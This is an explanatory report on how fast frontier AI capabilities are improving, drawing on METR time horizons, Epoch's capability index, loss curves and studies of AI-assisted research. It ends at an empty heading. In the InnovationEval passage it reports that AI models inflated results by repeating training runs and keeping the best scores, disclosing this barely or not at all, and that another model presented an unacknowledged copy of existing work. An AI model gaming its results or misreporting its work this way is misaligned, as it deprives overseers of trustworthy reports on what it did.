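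Counting only record-setters also tends to overstate what the best models can do. Every score contains some error, and the top-scoring model is more likely than the rest to have been lucky. If the error on each score is typically 1.5 points, the higher scorer of two equally able models will land about 0.8 points above its true level on average, and the highest of ten about 2.3. Testing ten models instead of two would therefore raise the record by about 1.5 points, or more than five weeks of progress at the recent rate, even if none was more able. The effect is smaller when the models' errors tend to go in the same direction, as when they all take the same faulty test.

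A fit that gives each release one point also counts small records as much as large ones. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points on the index, yet it has the same weight as o1. For this reason, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways: record-setters alone; the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and daily values along straight lines between consecutive records. The last version prevents more frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four, so the 2024 acceleration is probably not a result of release timing.

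A lull can likewise be mistaken for a plateau. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September. The trend line had reached 165.2 by then, so the frontier was about ten weeks behind the trend. By November, however, the record had risen to 174.

On METR's chart, the supply of tasks can have a similar effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. A later model that completed a few of those longer tasks would have seemed to jump ahead.

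### The stall claims of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news reports and some researchers claimed that pretraining was "hitting a wall", meaning that bigger training runs no longer brought the expected gains. Progress had been slow for a year after GPT-4. But the record for non-reasoning models then rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. These models hadn't stalled, though their scores don't show how much pretraining contributed, because they also benefited from improvements in the training that follows pretraining. Meanwhile, reasoning models had raised the overall record even further.

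The claim that progress was stalling returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 fell short of what many people had expected. A line fitted to the five previous record-holding reasoning models predicts a score of 150.5 for GPT-5. It scored 150.0, about two weeks behind the trend. The disappointment was reasonable only for someone who had expected progress to speed up sharply. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. The actual horizon was a little over two hours.

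Even so, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Six months later, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours. Cotra is among those who think progress has accelerated further since then.

### The S-curve hypothesis

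*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, presents the most developed argument for a plateau. The researchers made the case in two ways, the simpler of which was to fit a single S-curve to METR's horizons. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, then slows and approaches a ceiling. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, about eight months before the paper came out.

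The more elaborate version treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning, and the second term applies only to reasoning models. In the fit, base abilities passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, when one technology slows, the next can keep the total growing, so that a series of S-curves looks like a single exponential, but growth ends if no new technology arrives.

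The researchers also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. Growth is exponential at first, slows each time a component levels off, and stops after the last one does. The growth rate can only fall in this version, but METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both began growing faster in 2024. The researchers' argument therefore depends on the fuller model, in which reasoning can add a separate burst of growth.

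How well each curve fits depends heavily on how one measures error. The single S-curve missed the known horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But squared errors in minutes give the early models almost no weight. A 50% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 50% miss on a 4-minute one. METR fits its line to logarithms, where the two count equally. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, and accepted that continued exponential growth was too.

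METR answers such proposals by arguing that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The table shows this for two invented S-curves. Both start with a 10-minute horizon that doubles every six months, but one has a ceiling 100 times as high as the other.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 100,000 minutes |
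|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 139 | 160 |
| 4 | 721 | 2,496 |

After two years, the curves differ by 15%, while METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Nobody could tell which curve was right until the horizon was well on its way to the ceiling. For the same reason, METR's data can't rule out a distant ceiling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to the horizons about equally well, including one that levels off. Even the others differ widely. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, the straight line gives a date between mid-2031 and late 2033, and one of the accelerating curves gives a date between mid-2028 and early 2032.

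Later results count against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when METR's frontier was between o3's 91 minutes and GPT-5's 137, implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. METR's newer tasks gave GPT-5 a longer horizon, and adjusting for that raises the ceiling to about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. That result alone was not conclusive, because its interval began at 5.3 hours and METR found that the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. But by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week. Even if its true horizon were 60% lower, at 16 hours, it would be more than twice the ceiling.

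The two-technology version took longer to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, when it began to flatten. The results since then count against both forecasts, which were too low. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on the newer tasks, the original doubling time of seven months would have given a horizon of only about 14 hours by September 2026.

The hypothesis predicts a plateau only if no breakthrough on the scale of reasoning occurs. Without an agreed test of what counts as a breakthrough, its defenders could explain any continued growth by saying that there must have been one. *Position*, a version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats the claim more firmly, with the subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

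Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, lists the forecast first among S-curves that people predicted too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates. The essay accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but recommends that someone who knows nothing about the causes assume a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives AI progress about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

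The rule's reliability depends on the choice of starting date. Applied to the faster trend that began with reasoning models in September 2024, it gives about a 55% chance that the trend will speed up or slow down within two years. A long record of improvement is therefore better evidence that AI will keep improving than that it will do so at its current speed.

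## Working out why the pace changed

Whether AI keeps improving at its current pace depends on what caused that pace. Suppose the top score on an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, and a limit lies 60 points above today's best score. AI will pass the limit in two years if the cause of the faster pace lasts, but in three and a half years if the cause runs out after six months and the old pace returns.

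The table lists the main candidates and what to expect next from each.

| Cause | What to expect next |
|---|---|
| More computing power | The faster pace lasts while companies keep adding chips at the faster rate |
| Better algorithms, found by people | It lasts while the supply of good researchers keeps growing as quickly |
| Reinforcement learning at scale | It fades once this training takes up most of the available compute |
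| A backlog of ideas released together | A jump, then a return to something like the old speed |
| AI doing AI research | It lasts or quickens, unless problems get harder faster than AI gets better at them |

These causes overlap. Researchers may find better algorithms because they have more chips for experiments, or because AI writes their code. Growth in computing power can't explain a change of pace unless that growth has itself become faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is very fast, but it is a single rate for the whole period, so it doesn't show that growth sped up.

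Reinforcement learning has a more definite limit. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 5% to 50% multiplies the compute spent on it by ten, on top of any growth in total compute, but can then double the share only once more. dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that the share is already too high to double again.

AI doing AI research is the only candidate cause that can reinforce itself, since more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes this loop but cautions that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

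### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic let METR staff study its research from inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, but did not try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models.

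In an assessment METR published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the error in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

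When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The lower figure is probably a better starting point for forecasting when a model from any company will pass a limit, because Anthropic may have spent part of the year catching up.

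The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If the old speed was 100 and the new one 190, AI would account for 72 of the additional 90, and without it Anthropic's speed would be 118.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed to the change in pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

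Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

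The two main findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust. METR's chart of AECI is public, and several outsiders have drawn their own trend lines through it. The 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, close to the 1.97 that METR calculated from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

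### Other readings of the same trend

nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's break is the reinforcement-learning gain arriving a year late, objects that the doublings do not add up. If reasoning models doubled the speed of progress in 2024, and AI assistance doubled it again in late 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did. It isn't, because each company has doubled its speed only once. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, since the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's may not need them as an explanation either.

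Some figures from Kaplan's article of 4 December complicate this account. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists them, showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic released the three models over about eight months, so post-training was already adding about 15 points a year well before the break. Anthropic was using reinforcement learning before late 2025, although it may have greatly expanded that training then.

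If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's trend should now stay straight and eventually flatten. But a straight line wouldn't refute METR's explanation, because researchers solve the easier problems first, and AI's growing help might only just make up for the difficulty of those that remain. A second upward bend would be more informative, because a single late arrival of reinforcement learning could not easily explain it.

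dprkay reads METR's chart as one jump plus a smaller change in slope. The jump comes with Claude Mythos, which replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, and the index then rises at 1.63 times the earlier slope. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to put Mythos to use changes the factor to 1.69.

A jump with no change in slope fits the data badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue for such a jump from the public models alone, but not after adding the unreleased models that METR plotted.

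For forecasting, whether the slope changed matters more than whether METR's or dprkay's reading is right. For example, if the old slope was 15 points a year and scores jumped without the slope changing, AI would pass a limit 40 points above the current score in 2.7 years. It would take 1.6 years at 1.63 times the old slope and 1.4 years at 1.9 times, a difference of only about three months.

dprkay also allows that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already believed. METR's own staff had believed something else, however. According to Mowshowitz, they did not expect a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

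### What the loss curves add

Pretraining loss is a partial check on these explanations, because companies measure it before a model goes through reinforcement learning. If the loss starts to fall faster, reinforcement learning can't be the direct cause.

On 22 November Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started falling again with GPT-5.3.

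Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration from February 2026, but the figure depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The factor of seven compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. The loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rate since February, 0.156 a year, is at most about twice that.

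A backlog of unused research and computing power could explain both the slow period and the sudden fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points to reports that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit, in a few progressively larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

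The size of the fall, from 0.91 to 0.76, is consistent with a backlog. If that drop of 0.15 represents three years of research, two of them delayed, the underlying rate is 0.05 a year, which is slower than the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, but in 14 to 19 months at 0.05 a year. If the backlog explanation is right, the loss should fall noticeably more slowly during 2027.

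OpenAI's curve may also exaggerate the break. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and the loss is an average per token. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a passage has a total loss of 270, the average is 0.90 when it is split into 300 tokens and about 0.95 when it is split into 285, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. This could have hidden some progress in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's whole shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

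The curve also depends on what the test sample contains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining still yields gains, and cites deciding how much code to train on as an example of the unglamorous work behind them. But training on more code would lower the loss on a sample of code without necessarily making the model better at anything else.

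Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses since the first Claude model of 2023. The figures cover three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes a large fall in loss for the November model and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The companies measure loss on different data, so readers can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values.

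METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits the account of delayed work at OpenAI better than the idea that reinforcement learning alone sped Anthropic up, since some of Anthropic's improvement appears before that training starts.

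### Why the indices show no matching break

If OpenAI's pretraining improved so abruptly in early 2026, its models' test results should have improved abruptly too. METR finds no break at that time in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

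They suggest that a model's test results depend on both how well it predicts each token, which loss measures, and how well it uses a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Models can write as much as they need on the tests in the indices, so both abilities raise their scores. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in long reasoning while the loss was flat and mostly in prediction since then, leaving the total on a fairly straight line.

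Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives separate evidence that models can improve without a lower loss. It covers reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these downloadable models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore occurred without any improvement in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture, but it may not carry over to the leading companies' models.

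A rough calculation shows how much METR's hypothesis requires. Kaplan's figures give GPT-4.5 a loss about 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and an AECI score 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year. Some of the 10 points must have come from better training after pretraining, but even a quarter of the ratio would add 14 points a year, the index's entire usual rise.

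Progress in long reasoning would then have had to almost stop in 2026 for the index to stay on its old line. That could have happened if OpenAI moved people and compute from one kind of training to the other. Alternatively, lower loss on OpenAI's own code may now bring less general ability than before, or the indices may be slow to reflect the change.

### Algorithms against computing power

Neither loss nor an index shows whether a model improved because it used more compute or used it more efficiently. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Developers often describe an algorithmic advance as a compute multiplier. A new method that reaches the old result with half the compute has a multiplier of two.

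Kaplan's evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心, McCandlish added that many took far fewer and that people often overestimate the number.

This makes larger training runs an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, which is consistent with what METR found in the company's records. Chips still matter because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company can find better algorithms sooner by running more experiments, even if its final training runs stay the same size. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

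### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra calculates how much AI must speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of progress. The need for experiments is central to the calculation. The answer is much more than a factor of two, for three reasons.

The calculation begins by splitting progress into a part from better algorithms, a, and a part from larger training runs, c. Both are growth rates, so they add up. If total progress doubles while training runs keep growing as before, algorithms have to supply all of the increase:

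2(a + c) = a′ + c

a′ / a = 2 + c / a

Here a′ is the new rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, a′ is three times a. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, a′ is 2.5 times a. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Next comes the effect of experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a standard economic formula known as Cobb–Douglas:

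rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives the range of four to nine.

Diminishing returns raise the figure further. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up is about tenfold. That would be as if each researcher did everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and meeting. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve as much, since they would have to coordinate.

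The result is sensitive to its assumptions, which the table varies one at a time before allowing for diminishing returns. In all but the last three rows, algorithmic progress speeds up two to three times, as in Cotra's range.

| Assumption | Speed-up of labour needed |
|---|---|
| Labour and experiments matter equally | 4 to 9 times |
| Labour has 70% of the weight | 2.7 to 4.8 times |
| Labour has 30% of the weight | 10 to 39 times |
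| Overall progress doubles, and algorithms used to contribute four times as much as training compute | 5.1 times |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, with equal contributions from algorithms and training compute | 2.6 times |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast, with equal contributions | 25 times |

Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated points towards the row with 5.1. The last two rows, which use the ends of the range that METR would not have found surprising, differ almost tenfold. The weight of labour matters just as much, and nobody has measured it well. Cobb–Douglas also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, because the most important ideas need large test runs, even infinitely fast researchers might not double the pace.

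The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers at least four times as fast has a reason to doubt that it has doubled the company's progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took a position close to this in response to Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain. It took "fourfold" to mean that the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical employees could do four hours' work in every hour, and it considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

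Cotra cites informal polls at Anthropic as support. In October, staff there said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and said its own research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

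People may also be thinking of only part of their job. If AI makes someone 12 times faster at programming, and programming took half their time, they do their whole job only 1.8 times as fast. The agreement between 10 and 12 is therefore weak support, especially since reasonable assumptions can give any figure from about three to more than 20.

### A test of AI working alone

A more direct way to learn what AI contributes is to give it a research problem and no human help. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch chose a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that improved on a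 strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when compared over equal training time. The figure was 35% before accounting for how much the method slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

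Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which raises the score by luck even when the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats at all. People would have to check every result of this kind, which would take some of the time that AI saves.

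Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. These failures suggest that AI has trouble carrying out research ideas, not just thinking of them.

The test covers one paper and a few models, and it excludes the most capable models inside the companies. Its result is also consistent with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's 80% figure mostly concerns AI that helps people. A researcher who has ideas and recognises a bad result can benefit greatly from an assistant that programs quickly but has poor judgement.

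The test matters more for judging how long the speed-up can last. If a tenth of research work still needs people and gets no faster, AI can't speed up the whole by more than ten times, however good it becomes at the rest. According to Cotra, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the current pace, so a fixed limit on that help would eventually slow progress back towards its old speed. The cost of running the models could slow progress sooner. Using OpenAI's figures, dprkay notes that by mid-August the top tenth of its researchers by AI use were each running up at least $7,500 a day, after a doubling in about five weeks. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable.

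In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its compute. Regular figures would let readers compare the dates of changes in these measures with the dates of changes in pace. Better research methods take time to reach a finished model, and dprkay guesses that the delay for pretraining is perhaps three to six months. If AI's share of the work first rose sharply in spring 2026, that rise could not have caused the break of October 2025, but it could have caused the fall in loss that Anthropic recorded in November 2026.

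## Checking benchmark gains against real work

Faster progress on tests matters to an employer or a regulator only if it carries over into real work. The most detailed evidence on this comes from software development and AI research, where some companies keep records of what their AI agents do.

### Why passing a test and doing the job can differ

Unlike a good test question, a request at work seldom contains everything needed to answer it. Many programming tests reuse problem reports from real software projects. OpenAI explains that people wrote these reports for colleagues who could ask questions, often over a long exchange, so the report, the final code and the automatic checks don't always match. This is one reason the checks in SWE-bench Verified reject some working solutions, which can make AI look worse than it is.

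Goals are also less clear at work than in benchmarks, since people often discover what they want only when they see a first attempt. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

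Work also demands more reliability than most tests. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step job without an error only 35% of the time. Whether such an agent is still useful depends on how much effort it takes to catch its mistakes. If a person briefs the agent, checks the result and redoes the task after a failure, then:

expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × h

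Here c is the time spent on briefing and checking, p is the agent's chance of success and h is the time the person would need without AI. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, the expected time is 2.1 hours if briefing and checking take half an hour, a saving of almost a third. If they take an hour and a half, the expected time is 3.1 hours, and the person would do better to work alone. The formula holds only if the person notices every failure. An unnoticed mistake can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

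### Code that passes the checks but not the review

Automatic checks show whether code does what they test for, but not whether a project's maintainers would accept it. In March, METR (2026) published a comparison of these two standards using SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and decided whether they would accept each one.

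Reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic checks. LeadDev gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model. Some changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the software, and some did not do the main thing requested.

Reviewers disagree even about good code, so the researchers mixed in changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. If reviewers accepted 70% of those changes and 35% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted rate would be 35% divided by 70%, or 50%. daily.dev reports that after this kind of adjustment, the agents did about half as well as their benchmark scores suggested. A score of 60% would then correspond to roughly 30% of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction.

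That discount is probably too large for current use. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after criticism, whereas a human contributor could. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models could do. It also found signs that quality, as maintainers judge it, was improving more slowly than the scores, but this evidence was weaker.

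### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI has tried to measure success on requests its staff actually make. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed how the company's research organisation used coding agents from January to July. The study counted everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

An AI classifier used the records of each session to estimate how long the task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose in several ranges of task length, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

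Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort a success rate in either direction. If 100 requests produce 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain results, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. Research tasks may be especially likely to have uncertain outcomes, because a failed experiment can mean either that the agent made a mistake or that the idea was bad.

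OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* study (November 2026) used an updated method and reported success without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success differed even more between kinds of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counted the other 75% as failures. That overstates the problem, because agents completed some of those tasks with help.

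Researchers find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews, however, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Kinniment and colleagues also found models weakest on tasks that need judgement.

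### How a change in delegation changes the trend

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they hand over to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due to better models alone. The table shows how large this effect could be, using invented figures for an organisation with only two kinds of task.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are monitoring | 20% | 50% |
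| Success at monitoring | 60% | 70% |
| Success at difficult coding | 15% | 20% |
| Overall success | 24% | 45% |

The overall rate nearly doubled, although the agents improved by only 5 to 10 points at each kind of work. With the March mix of requests, the October agents would have scored 30%. Better agents therefore account for 6 of the 21 points, and the change in the mix of requests accounts for the rest.

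Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Its September study shows that researchers used agents mainly to write code in January, and that their use of agents to monitor runs and give technical help had grown notably by August. The November study also found a high success rate, 79%, for monitoring. Researchers may have learned which requests the agents handle well, or how to word them.

Delegation can also bias the trend downwards, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this bias, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

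A company could separate the two effects by keeping a sample of old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running each new model on them. If that costs too much, it can report the success rate for each kind of task and average the rates using a fixed mix of tasks. The second method doesn't account for changes within each kind of task.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam, who argues that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, estimated METR horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with horizons inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

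Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

A rough calculation supports Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI. It places the two bands of task length at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's curve through the published success rates.

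| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly changed, which fits Naam's finding that it grew much more slowly than forecasts predicted. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's latest tasks. The two horizons grew at different rates because success rose by similar amounts in both bands, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are also far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data, so they depend heavily on the curve's shape. The 50% horizon therefore gives much weaker support than the 80% horizon to the claim that progress on real work is very slow.

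#### Converting index scores into hours

Naam's ratios also depend on how ECI scores are converted to time horizons. Claude Fable 5, which held the record on 1 September, scored 12.5 points more than GPT-5. If the horizon doubles with every five points, Fable 5's should be about 5.7 times as long as GPT-5's. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on METR's older tasks and would be about 39 minutes on the newer ones if the slope of the curve stayed the same. Fable 5's would then be 2.4 hours on the older tasks and 3.7 hours on the newer ones, both far below 26.7 hours.

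METR's direct measurement of GPT-6 Astra gives a longer horizon, about 40 hours at 50% success. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours for Astra, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is therefore plausible for a model about as capable as Astra, but 133 is probably several times too high.

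Critics who consider the ECI unsuitable for this purpose have a good case against the larger ratio, but they can't dismiss the gap entirely, because it appears even without the index. Astra's 40 hours at 50% success is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October data.

#### Impossible tasks and Anthropic's lead

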